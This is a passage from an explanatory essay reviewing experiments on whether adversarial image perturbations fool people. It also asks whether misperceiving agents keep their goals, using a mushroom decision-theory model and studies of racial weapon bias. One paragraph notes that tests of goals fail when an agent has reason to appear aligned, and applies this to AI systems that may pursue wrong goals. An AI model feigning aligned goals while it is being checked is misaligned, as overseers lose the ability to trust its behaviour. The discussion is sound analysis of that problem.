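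Klein and colleagues did not use adversarial perturbations, so their result does not change the 4 to 9 point figure. It is evidence against the idea that a person who sees an image only briefly is effectively a feedforward network. The statistical reason for the time limit doesn't depend on that idea.

### Why people with more time were not fooled

After the main experiment, the team emailed some of the pictures to 13 people, who could look for as long as they liked. One picture showed a spider, perturbed towards "snake". Four of the six people who had seen it briefly in the experiment had called it a snake, but none of the 13 did. Elsayed concludes in a slide presentation that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, although an emailed survey is weak evidence for that.

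The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label people had given the clean photograph. This assumes that the perturbation did not turn the photograph into a picture of something else. In support, they found that people with no time limit could generally still see what the original showed. A viewer who answered wrongly after a glimpse would presumably agree, after a longer look, that the answer was wrong.

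One exception, in the earlier version of the paper, is a picture of a cat that looks like a dog however long one studies it, although the cat's white whiskers and the original outline of its head are still visible if one looks for them. Elsayed and colleagues asked whether such a picture is objectively a dog, or a cat that fools people into seeing a dog, and left the question open.

The researchers offered two explanations for why most of the pictures failed to fool people who had time to look. They thought it likely that extra time allows feedback and deliberate thought to correct the first impression. If so, people are vulnerable when rushed, but with time they have a defence that the ten networks lacked, and networks with feedback might gain some of it. The attack may instead have been too weak. The networks resemble the brain only roughly, and perturbations optimised against closer imitations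 might fool people even after a long look. In that case, people are more vulnerable than the experiment could show, and they are protected because nobody has a good enough copy of the human visual system to attack.

The response times don't clearly support the first explanation. In the false condition, the bias towards the target was significant in fast responses but not in slow ones. However, the mask had already replaced the picture, so answering slowly gave people more time to think but not to look at it. Elsayed and colleagues interpret fast responses as confident ones, made when the perturbation had given people a clear impression. On that reading, the slow answers came from pictures on which the perturbation hadn't worked well, and answering slowly didn't itself reduce the bias. Since people chose their own speed, the data also fit the reading that extra time to think reduced it.

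When the right answer was available, the pattern seemed to reverse. On average, people responded more slowly to perturbed pictures than to clean or flipped ones, although the difference was significant in only two comparisons. The researchers suggested that the hint of a cat in the perturbation might conflict with the dog in the photograph and slow the response.

### The same task without a time limit

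Veerabadran and colleagues later gave the cat and dog task to 50 people online, with no time limit. The participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong and 8.9% of the flipped ones, which suggests that looking longer does not always correct the perturbation's influence. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range for the timed experiment, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the participants, screens and viewing conditions differed.

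This is a problem for both the claim that the effect mostly vanishes with time and the original result. Veerabadran and colleagues recognized that a perturbation as large as 32 might hide the parts of the animal that people need to tell a cat from a dog. The flipped control does not rule this out. If the marks in a perturbation break up the outline of a dog's muzzle, the same marks turned upside down might fall on the carpet and leave the muzzle visible. People would then make more errors with the perturbation the right way up, at any viewing time, without having seen anything like a cat.

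The 2018 researchers looked through their pictures for patterns and found some that fit this worry and some that didn't. Some perturbations disrupted the edges of objects, which would hide information. Others strengthened edges, created new boundaries between textures or changed the texture itself, which could add false information. The perturbations also made use of dark areas, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see. The researchers called these observations informal and had no experiment showing which changes mattered.

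The false condition is the best evidence that the perturbations do more than hide features. Covering up parts of an aeroplane should not steer people towards "dog" on the pictures aimed at "dog" and towards "cat" on the others, so at least some of the influence must come from what the perturbation adds. But those pictures had the higher limit of 40 and no right answer to compete with, so the results don't establish how much of the 4 to 9 points comes from false hints and how much from missing parts.

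The proportion matters for the comparison with machines. Someone who mistakes a dog for a cat because its muzzle is hidden has made an ordinary mistake. That would satisfy step 1, but it would hardly show that people share the classifiers' peculiar weakness. A better test would use perturbations too small to hide anything. Veerabadran and colleagues later used limits as low as 2, with no limit on viewing time.

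## Fooling people who have time to look

### Which omelette looks more like a cat

A perturbation that moves each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255 is too faint to hide a dog's muzzle or to make anyone who has time to look call a dog a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore asked people to compare two perturbed versions of one photograph. They left both versions side by side on the screen for as long as people wanted and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Often the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. Since both versions came from the same photograph, people with no sensitivity to the perturbations would choose each version half the time.

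About 390 people took part online in each of the three experiments, and each person answered 104 questions. Eight were checks with an obvious answer, such as a choice between an ordinary cat and an ordinary dog, and the researchers discarded the data of people who failed them. The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six networks at once, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Because participants would sit at different distances from different screens, the researchers optimised the perturbations to stay effective when rotated, shifted or resized.

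| | Photograph | The two versions | Question | Choices that matched the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | A cat | One perturbed towards "cat", one away from it | Which is more cat-like? | 53% to 55% |
| Experiment 3 | Not a cat | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 55% to 57% |
| Experiment 4 | Neither a cat nor a truck | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or, in other blocks, more truck-like?) | 55% to 57% |

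The table uses cats as the example, but each experiment covered four categories or pairs of categories. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four limits. The bias grew with the limit. With a limit of 2, people in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice on 52% of trials. This effect is tiny but, with so many participants, very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). A network not used to make the pictures made the predicted choice on 85.3%.

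Experiments 2 and 3 could each have a more mundane explanation. A perturbation towards "cat" might sharpen a picture of a cat, and one away from "cat" might blur it. A mirrored perturbation has the same strength as the original but may stand out less against the photograph, so people might have chosen whichever version looked more distorted. The researchers confirmed that the unmirrored versions did look more distorted, but a further control indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

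Experiment 4's result is the hardest to explain away, because the experiment used the same two pictures for both questions. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted version would pick it for both "cat" and "truck", and would match the networks only half the time. The experiment's weakness is that the question hardly makes sense, so people may have had different ideas of what makes an omelette cat-like. But that would make their answers more random and should not push them towards the networks' answer.

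The 2018 experiment with briefly shown images used much larger perturbations, which might have misled people mainly by covering up parts of the animal. Together, the three experiments settle that doubt. A change of 2 steps is too small to cover up anything, so at that size people must be swayed by something the perturbation adds.

A fifth experiment compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. When 396 people were asked which of the two looked more like the target category, they reliably chose the perturbations from self-attention networks. Those perturbations also contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edges (0.16), so part of the perturbations' effect on people may come from faint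 outlines.

### What a bias of a few points means

Viewers could choose correctly 52% of the time without any of them seeing a cat. Someone asked which of two white walls is pinker might do about as well without believing that either wall is pink. Suppose each version of the omelette gives a viewer some impression of cat-likeness, that this impression varies randomly from one look to the next, and that the viewer picks the version with the stronger impression. To produce a score of 52%, the perturbation has to shift the difference between the two impressions by only about one twentieth of that difference's standard deviation. Even 57% takes a shift of less than one fifth.

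The participants seem to have known what they were looking at. When Veerabadran's team asked people to identify what was in single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors, even with a perturbation limit of 16. Elsayed and Mozer report that people in the paired experiments typically felt their choices were arbitrary. The perturbations influenced those choices, but people still recognized the omelette as an omelette. These experiments therefore support step 1 of the argument less than they seem to, because step 1 is the claim that people can be led into perceptual error, and a faint leaning in a forced choice is not an error.

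Psychologists had already argued over how much forced choices can reveal. In the eight experiments of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told 1,800 people that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures, and asked them to guess the labels. The pictures included abstract patterns that networks confidently label as objects, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with misleading textures. When people chose between two labels for each abstract pattern, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to how machines misclassify.

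Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and showed that the 88% figure overstates the agreement between people and the network. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network about once, so a person who matched it only twice counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, about 45% of people guessing at random would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. It was high on a few, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like one.

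New experiments by the same group supported the same conclusion. They used wrong labels that shared a colour or shape with the pattern, which brought agreement close to chance. They also swapped the patterns, using for each category the one that other people had judged least like it. Agreement then fell below chance, although the network was just as confident about these patterns. Finally, they generated pictures resembling television static, each of which a network confidently labelled as an object. People matched none of these pictures to its label more often than chance.

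The reanalysis is convincing about the size of the agreement, but Zhou and Firestone make a point that is useful for judging all of these experiments. A cloud can look like a dog without looking to *be* a dog. A classifier that has to pick a label from a list can't express this difference, and neither can a person with two buttons. The question "Which image looks more cat-like?" is about resemblance, so a person who picks an omelette has made a perceptual error only if it looks to be a cat.

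Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. They blamed the limits of the human eye, noting that some such perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. On this view, people might share the networks' weakness but not see finely enough to show it. Dujmović and colleagues replied that networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, even though people clearly see such changes and ignore them. So eyesight can't be the whole difference, although it may well be part of it.

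### Perturbations from robustified networks

Perturbations affect people far more when the attacker designs them against a robustified network. Such a network is mostly unaffected by the faint speckling that fools an ordinary classifier, so the attacker has to change something more substantial to get a different answer, perhaps something that people also use to recognize images.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared four versions of one network, one ordinary and three robustified to different degrees. They perturbed photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, cats, crabs and insects. Some perturbations were meant to make the network give any wrong answer, and others to make it give a particular one. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it. They could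 then take as long as they liked to click one of nine buttons, each labelled with a kind of animal.

The limit applied to the total distance between the original and the altered picture, and the largest distance in the main results was 30. Each picture had 150,528 pixel values, the square root of which is about 388. If every value changes equally, a distance of 30 changes each one by 30/388, or 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 20 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation can also change some values by much more and leave others alone. A distance of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, and random noise up to that distance doesn't stop people recognising what a picture shows. For pictures of this size, the limit of 32 per value in the 2018 experiment allows a distance of up to 48.7, and Veerabadran's limits of 2 and 16 allow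 up to about 3 and 24.

Perturbations from the ordinary network barely changed people's answers either. But with perturbations from the best robustified network, at a distance of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

The 60% is better evidence than the 90%. A person who could make out nothing and pressed one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original animal 89% of the time, so the 90% figure is what one would expect if the perturbations had only made the pictures unrecognisable. But unrecognisable pictures would not lead most people to the attacker's choice. To reach 60%, about 55% of the answers would have to come from people who saw the target, even if everyone else guessed at random. The original animal was also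 among the buttons, so the target had to look like a better answer than the animal in the photograph.

The attack needed much smaller changes than a cruder method, which fades the photograph towards another photograph of the target animal. With the best network, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a distance of 9, compared with 47 for the cruder method. The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time. A moderately robustified network worked best. The least robustified version affected people much less, and the most robustified one needed somewhat larger changes.

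In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues found much the same results for exposures anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The longest exposure gave people ample time to recognise a dog, though it was still not unlimited viewing.

The results are consistent with the experiments on pairs of pictures, because a perturbation that tips 52% or even 57% of choices between two omelettes would hardly show up when people have to name a clearly visible animal. But they conflict with the common generalisation that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests that this still holds after a decade of work on defences, and explains it by the set of pictures that a system accepts as, for example, a cat. In a network, this set extends in far more directions than it does in people, so almost any picture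 has a member of the set close by. This explanation fits ordinary networks well, but it fits the best robustified network in Gaziv's experiment less well, because people needed only about twice the perturbation to reach the same rate of wrong answers as a second network of the same type. However, Reznik and colleagues tested pictures on which robustified networks disagree with each other, and found that the match between people and such networks is far from general.

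### Recordings from monkeys

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had a reason to expect that people would be vulnerable. A year earlier, two of them had been part of a team that attacked single sites in a monkey's brain (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*). The sites were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision where cells respond to faces and objects. Because nobody can read off a brain's connections, the team used a robustified network as a stand-in. They showed the monkey thousands of pictures for a tenth of a second each and adjusted the network to predict the recordings. Then they used the network to design stronger perturbations for the next day, and repeated this for six days.

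They divided the change a perturbation caused in a site's response by how much the response normally varies between unrelated photographs. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the response about as much as swapping the photograph for another. Units in an ordinary network scored above 10. The 21 sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the usual belief that brains are more robust, but units in robustified networks were slightly less sensitive still. The stand-in was also imperfect, so the monkey's cells could only be more sensitive than measured.

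The perturbations were very small. At a distance of 1, people who saw an original and its altered copy one after the other correctly judged whether the two were identical 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A distance of about 2.5 was enough to make a site respond to a picture that normally had little effect on it as strongly as to its preferred category. At a distance of 10, the response averaged 310 impulses a second, compared with 216 for the preferred category.

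Guo and colleagues called this an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust but its individual parts are sensitive. They suggested that primates might not recognise objects as robustly as people think, or that the brain might correct the errors by combining many cells or at a later stage. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox unless single cells stand for categories. If the brain represents "dog" by the joint activity of many cells, disturbing one of them need not change what the animal sees. They assumed that the perturbations had not fooled the monkey, but nobody had checked, because the monkey only had to keep its gaze steady.

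The experiment on people suggests that both explanations are partly right. Human judgements do change, but at a larger distance than the monkey's cells. People started to choose the attacker's target at around 9, while a site changed its preference at about 2.5. The comparison is rough because the species and tasks differ, but the gap is what one would expect if perception pools many sensitive cells. The recordings bear only indirectly on step 1, because a cell firing at the wrong picture is not a mistaken judgement.

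### Digits that divide their viewers

Researchers have since tried to steer perception more precisely. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from single sites to populations of neurons. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make different people see different things in the same picture. Their diffusion model drew handwritten digits while one classifier guided the drawing towards, for example, a 3 and another guided it towards a 7. When 246 people labelled almost 20,000 of these images, their answers for most images were mainly one or both of the intended digits.

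Next, 18 people each labelled several hundred digits in the laboratory. The team adjusted a separate network to each person's answers, then used pairs of networks to draw new digits that one person should read one way and their partner the other way. Partners split over these digits about 3% more often than over the earlier ones. When they split between the two intended digits, the share who did so in the planned direction rose by about 12%. This is a small gain from a modest amount of data, but it shows that an attacker can learn something about how a particular person sees.

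Wei and colleagues controlled what people saw in this experiment, but they didn't cause any errors. The digits were new drawings that nobody had written as a 3 or a 7, so when one person saw a 3 and their partner saw a 7, there was no correct answer.

### Whether anyone was fooled

The same doubt applies to the altered photographs. If nearly everyone who looks at an altered photograph of a dog sees a cat, and keeps seeing one, perhaps it is now a picture of a cat. In that case the attacker has changed what the picture shows, and the viewers have reported it correctly.

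A small distance between two pictures doesn't rule this out. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, and the edited picture was at a distance of 19 from the original. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry gave a distance of 22. Both distances are below the 30 that Gaziv's team allowed, but a viewer who reports a pineapple hasn't fallen for an illusion. Guo and colleagues made the same complaint about the 2018 experiment, writing that at a distance of 48.7 an attacker could change people's answers just by pasting in the target object.

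Tramèr and colleagues define a picture's true label as the one human labellers give it, so a classifier that never changes its answer can be wrong. They altered handwritten digits by hand, changing each pixel by up to 40% of its range, until most labellers agreed on a different digit. This worked on 88 of 100 digits. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer under any change of this size on 87% of ordinary test digits. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits, because it usually kept its original answer when people saw a different digit.

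*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this happens in the standard test of robustness, which uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets an attack change each pixel value by at most 8. The team's best robustified network got 73.7% of 10,000 attacked pictures right. Three team members then labelled the 2,629 pictures it got wrong, and got about 64% of them right on average. Their accuracy was 25% higher on the unaltered originals, so the small size of the photographs doesn't explain all their mistakes.

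The team kept a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these (roughly 280), most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network, and the team judged that the altered picture clearly showed an object of the wrong kind. The other invalid pictures showed nothing clear. Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for exact percentages, but this test is stricter than most because the attack used the ordinary limit on how much a picture could be changed and was not designed to fool people.

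Fort (2025) describes a less formal test in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort attacked a strong defence with the same limit of 8, then showed a lecture audience two of the successful attack images and a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. Two hand-picked images and a short list of labels are weak evidence on their own, but the audience's answers are consistent with what Bartoldson and colleagues found. Fort asks whether such cases should count as successful attacks.

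Whether people who have time to look can be fooled depends on what makes a label right. Tramèr and colleagues assume that the right label is whatever people see when they look carefully. A perturbation that changes what everybody sees then also changes the right label, so people as a whole cannot be fooled, by definition. An individual still can be, for instance into giving a quick answer that a longer look would correct. The right label could instead be whatever was in front of the camera. By that standard, everyone who reports a cat in an altered photograph of something else is mistaken, but only in the way that people are mistaken about any skilfully doctored photograph. They see the picture well enough but are wrong about where it came from.

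The objection is strongest for the pictures that most clearly show the attacker's target, which probably include many of those behind the 60% figure. It doesn't apply to the faint bias in Veerabadran's experiments, since nobody thinks a change of 2 steps turns an omelette into a picture of a cat. It also doesn't apply to the spider that several people called a snake in 2018, because people with time to look no longer called it one. Other pictures fall between these cases, and people could still find the original animal in them. A better test would let people look for as long as they liked, tell them the photograph had started as a dog, and ask whether they could now see the dog. Anyone who found it and withdrew their first answer would have been fooled in the full sense.

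If the pictures have changed, the results from robustified networks are no longer evidence for step 1. Optical illusions and the briefly shown pictures are still enough to support the step as it stands, but the errors they cause are mild, such as a line that looks too long or a few extra mistakes per hundred glimpses. If the viewers were fooled, step 1 becomes much stronger, because people would misidentify most of the altered animals even without being rushed, and their weakness would be within about a factor of two of a robustified network's.

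Anyone who decides that the picture has changed must apply the same rule to machines. If most people are right that an altered picture shows a horse, a network that gives the same answer is right too. By Bartoldson's count, 28% of the pictures that fooled the best network were invalid, so the standard test counts some reasonable answers as errors. But most of the network's errors remain when those pictures are removed. Its score rises only from 73.7% to 79.5%, while the estimate for the human raters on the same pictures is 96.5%. The comparison strongly favors the raters because the attack targeted the network, not them.

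## What it means for goals to stay intact, and how one would tell

Step 2 of the argument is that people who misjudge what they see still want what they wanted before. The image experiments did not test this. The claim rests on common knowledge about people, and how much that supports it depends on what "goal" means.

### Tasks, preferences and values

A goal can be a task someone sets, such as pressing the left button for "cat". It can be a preference, such as wanting tea more than coffee this afternoon. Or it can be a lasting value, such as honesty or the welfare of one's children, which shapes many preferences and lasts longer than most of them. These often conflict within one person. A man who values his health may still want to smoke, and he may put out his cigarette only because a guard asks him to.

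Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to label or compare pictures, so the image experiments involve only tasks. The participants evidently kept doing as the researchers asked, because people pressing buttons at random would not have leaned towards the attacker's category. That is slight evidence that people keep to a task even when they misperceive an image. Neither study checked whether the participants' preferences changed, such as how much they liked dogs.

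Step 2 is still a reasonable guess. People often misread signs or wave at strangers by mistake, and they behave sensibly once they notice. But everyday experience would not reveal a small effect. It took thousands of trials to show that perturbations change people's answers at all, so if the same pictures shifted people's preferences by a similar amount, nobody would have noticed.

### The mushroom

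Decision theory separates an agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, from its goals, which are the values it gives them. To get the expected value of an act, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest expected value.

Suppose someone finds a mushroom in a wood. Eating it is worth 1 if it is edible and −10 if it is poisonous, and leaving it is worth 0. If p is the chance that it is edible, then

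expected value of eating = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−10) = 11p − 10

This is above zero only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. The mushroom is in fact poisonous, and the person gives it a 0.05 chance of being edible. Eating it then has an expected value of −9.45, so they leave it alone.

A perturbation could change this decision by changing the belief. If someone paints the cap so that p rises to 0.97, the expected value of eating becomes 0.67, and a person with ordinary values eats a poisonous mushroom. A perturbation could also leave the belief at 0.05 and change the values. If eating a poisonous mushroom is worth 1 and eating an edible one is worth −10, the expected value of eating is 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · (−10), or 0.45, and the person also eats it, so an observer sees the same act in both cases.

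Fooling an agent doesn't always make it more dangerous. If the prankster shows the painted cap to the person who wants poison, they will conclude it is probably edible and walk away.

### Telling the agent the truth

One act can't show whether the belief or the values are at fault, but an observer can find out by telling both people that the mushroom is poisonous. The person who was fooled will put it down, while the person who wants poison will eat it even more eagerly. The same test separated the thief from the woman with the wrong umbrella.

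It doesn't detect every change in values. A third person might like edible mushrooms as much as anyone but hardly mind poison, so that eating a poisonous one is worth −0.01. This person will eat any mushroom with more than about a 1% chance of being edible.

| | Believed chance that it is edible | Value if edible | Value if poisonous | Expected value of eating | What they do | After hearing it is poisonous |
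|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wants, not fooled | 0.05 | 1 | −10 | −9.45 | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Ordinary wants, fooled | 0.97 | 1 | −10 | 0.67 | Eats | Leaves it |
| Wants poison | 0.05 | −10 | 1 | 0.45 | Eats | Eats |
| Hardly minds poison | 0.05 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.04 | Eats | Leaves it |

Once told the truth, the careless person behaves just like the one who was fooled. To tell them apart, the observer has to offer mushrooms with known odds of being poisonous. At even odds, the careless person eats and the one who was fooled doesn't. If an edible mushroom is worth 1 and a poisonous one −L, the agent starts eating when the probability p that the mushroom is edible passes L/(1 + L), so the observer can infer from this switching point how much the agent minds poison. A proper test of step 2 would measure switching points before, during and after the error.

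The agent also has to believe what it hears. A carpenter who trusted her eyes over her tape measure would keep cutting the wrong rail even though her goals were sound. Timing matters too, since a perturbation might change what a person wants for half a second. The change would wear off before anyone could tell them the truth, and their goals would seem to have been sound throughout.

The test fails worst when agents have a reason to make their goals look intact. Suppose the person who wants poison knows that a warden bans anyone caught eating poisonous mushrooms on purpose. They would lose ten more mushrooms like this one if banned, so they put it down and thank the warden for the warning. Similarly, a thief confronted by the owner hands the umbrella back and apologises for the mix-up. The test is informative only when the agent gains nothing by passing or doesn't know that anyone is checking.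 Perceptual errors seldom give people a motive to pretend, so this is a small problem for optical illusions but a much larger one for research on prejudice and for AI systems that may be capable but pursue the wrong goal.

### Competence and performance

The mushroom model assumes that agents do what they have decided to do, but real agents sometimes slip. Psychologists commonly describe such slips by distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why native speakers sometimes say things like "I swimmed yesterday". They know the right form, but something stops them from using it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI.

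Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect the toys to fall. They might not know about gravity, or they might have poor control of their hands. Psychologists separated these possibilities with puppet shows, which babies can watch without using their hands. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did know. The same approach can confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among people might fail to speak English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

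Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, because a test suited to people can wrongly suggest a deep difference in how the two see. For example, people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly below a certain patch size. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches, which the researchers had chosen to suit people. When another team used a network's own responses to choose the patches, the network's accuracy dropped suddenly too.

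Firestone also cites the 2018 experiment, and takes its success with the imitation eye to mean that part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision comes from the eye, not from how the brain processes the signal. Later work has cast doubt on whether the imitation eye mattered, so this example now looks weaker.

Firestone's distinction is about knowledge rather than goals, but it allows for a case that the mushroom model leaves out, in which a person has the right belief and the right values and still picks up the wrong mushroom. However, anyone who wants to defend an agent's goals can then blame every bad act on performance, so that no behaviour would ever count against those goals. The examples of the babies and the chimpanzee suggest guarding against this by removing the obstacle and looking again. If haste caused a bad act, the person should act better with more time.

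Defenders of step 2 could also make the mistake of crediting people with steadier goals than anyone has measured. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes the same kind of mistake about abilities. It uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

### Mistaking tools for guns

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne published an experiment in which people had to say quickly whether an object was a gun or a tool. Just before the object, they saw a photograph of a Black or a White man's face. They called tools guns more often after a Black face. The result has held up well, and a meta-analysis of 30 studies found a small to medium effect. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the mistake. People might see the tool as a gun, which would be an error of belief. They might see it correctly but press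 the wrong button. Or the mistake might reflect hostility, or less concern about wronging a Black man, in which case it would involve their values.

In *Mental control and visual illusions*, Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby (2005) tried to separate misperception from loss of control. They showed 33 students a face for 200 milliseconds, then a gun or a tool for 100 milliseconds, then a mask, and gave them half a second to answer. After a Black face, the students called 11% of the tools guns and 6% of the guns tools. After a White face, the figures were 9% and 8%.

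The researchers split these errors into two parts with a simple model. With probability D, a person tells the objects apart and answers correctly. Otherwise, they answer "gun" with probability A, whatever the object was. This gives

share of guns called "gun" = D + (1 − D) · A

share of tools called "gun" = (1 − D) · A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives D, which is 0.83 after both a Black face (0.94 − 0.11) and a White face (0.92 − 0.09). So the face's race didn't affect how often people told the objects apart, but it did affect what they answered when they failed to. On average, A was 0.63 after a Black face and 0.48 after a White one. These results don't settle whether people saw a gun, because D falls whenever the answer doesn't follow the object, whether they saw it poorly or answered too hastily.

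To find out, the researchers asked the students how confident they were in each answer, with no time limit. The students were very confident in their correct answers and hardly confident in their errors, even those that fitted the stereotype. In a second experiment, 33 other students answered the question itself twice, first in a hurry and then at their own pace. A mask had covered the object before the first answer, so they could not look again. In the unhurried answers, D rose from 0.77 to 0.97 and race no longer influenced the answers.

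This is the closest test in the literature to the one with the mushroom. Nobody told the students the right answer, but when they had a moment longer, they turned out to know it already. Payne and colleagues point out that someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines would give the same wrong answer both times. They compare the students' error to the Stroop effect, in which a person asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue will often say "red" but knows at once that it was wrong.

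They admit that they can't rule out a very short illusion. A student might have seen a gun for a few hundred milliseconds, pressed the button, and then seen the tool for what it was. Recordings of brain activity count somewhat against this. A signal that accompanies conflict between responses was strongest when people called a tool a gun after a Black face, and it began to rise before they pressed the button. The review *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* reports that people with a larger signal also showed more control over their answers.

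The result changed when the pictures became harder to make out. *Stereotypic Vision* (Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2015) used a video game in which Black and White men appear in street scenes and other realistic settings, holding a gun or something harmless such as a phone. Players have to shoot the armed men and spare the others. In this version, each man was visible for only 175 milliseconds, and 58 people gave a hurried answer followed by an unhurried one. Their second answers were more accurate, so some of the first errors were slips, but the racial bias was about as strong in the second answers as in the first.

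The two results are compatible. Payne's team used large, clear pictures on a plain background, and had predicted that people with plenty of time would still make biased errors if the object was ambiguous. Correll and colleagues conclude that race changed what their players saw. Race may instead have changed how they guessed, since a player who never made out the object could take their time and still rely on a stereotype. This makes little difference to step 2, because mistakenly seeing a gun and mistakenly assuming there was one are both errors of belief.

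Correll's team also looked for signs that race acts like a reward. They used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a point that starts somewhere between two boundaries, "shoot" and "don't shoot", and drifts towards one of them as evidence comes in. Earlier experiments had shown that offering people a reward for one answer moves the starting point towards it, while making the object harder to see slows the drift. In two studies of the game, race had no detectable effect on the starting point, but the drift was faster for armed Black men than for armed White men. Race therefore seemed to work as a kind of evidence and not as a reason to want one answer, though it had little chance to move the starting point, because the man and the object appeared on the screen together and players could not know his race before the evidence started to arrive.

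For the task with faces, guns and tools, *The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification* (Laukenmann, 2023) reaches a conclusion closer to Payne's. Most of the bias is a greater readiness to answer "gun" after a Black face, but race also affects how well people tell the objects apart if they engage in racial profiling. The question is still disputed, and the later review *Priors and prejudice* still presents these findings as evidence that stereotypes alter the perception of objects.

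That leaves attitudes. Amodio and Devine (2006) distinguish prejudice, which is a negative feeling towards members of a group, from stereotypes, which are beliefs about the group that a culture passes on. A feeling is not quite a goal, but it is closer to one than a stereotype is. Several findings suggest that people can make the weapon error without hostility:

- African American participants show the bias as well as White ones.
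- In *Best laid plans*, Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002) gave people different goals for the task. Those who tried to avoid using race showed a larger bias than people without such instructions, as did those who deliberately used it.
- People who planned in advance to think "safe" whenever they saw a Black face showed a smaller bias.

The abstract of *Weapon Bias* likewise describes the error as one that needs no "intentional racial animus". On this evidence, a person can want and try to be fair, yet press "gun" and realize a second later that the object was a wrench. This is a good example of sound goals with bad conduct. Sound goals may do little to protect other people, since a police officer who recognizes the mistake after firing can't undo the shot.

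But the students' second answers only show what they believed. A person can report correctly that a man was holding a phone and still care too little about the risk of shooting him. To detect that, researchers would have to vary the odds and the stakes and look for the point at which people switch, as with the mushrooms. People who have their own reasons for avoiding prejudice tend to show more control in the task, so what they care about may play some part. Participants can also guess what such a study is about, which gives them a reason to look fair, so psychologists prefer tasks that measure attitudes indirectly.

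### Brain damage

Neurologists have seen far more drastic failures of perception than any experimenter can produce. People with visual agnosia can't recognise things by sight, although their eyes work and they can still think and speak normally. Oliver Sacks described a music teacher with the condition who got up to leave, reached for his hat, and took hold of his wife's head. He wanted his hat but was wrong about where it was. The story clearly illustrates a failure of perception that leaves goals intact, but it is an anecdote from a doctor who was also a gifted writer, and he may have shaped it for effect.

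The best-studied patient is a woman known as DF, who suffered carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. Her case was key evidence for the theory of two visual systems, as its founders, Milner and Goodale, recall with Whitwell in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (2014). DF can't identify objects by their shape. In one test, researchers showed her a slot set at various angles. The angles she reported bore little or no relation to the actual ones. But she had no difficulty putting a card through the slot when asked, and *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes video recordings in which her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved.

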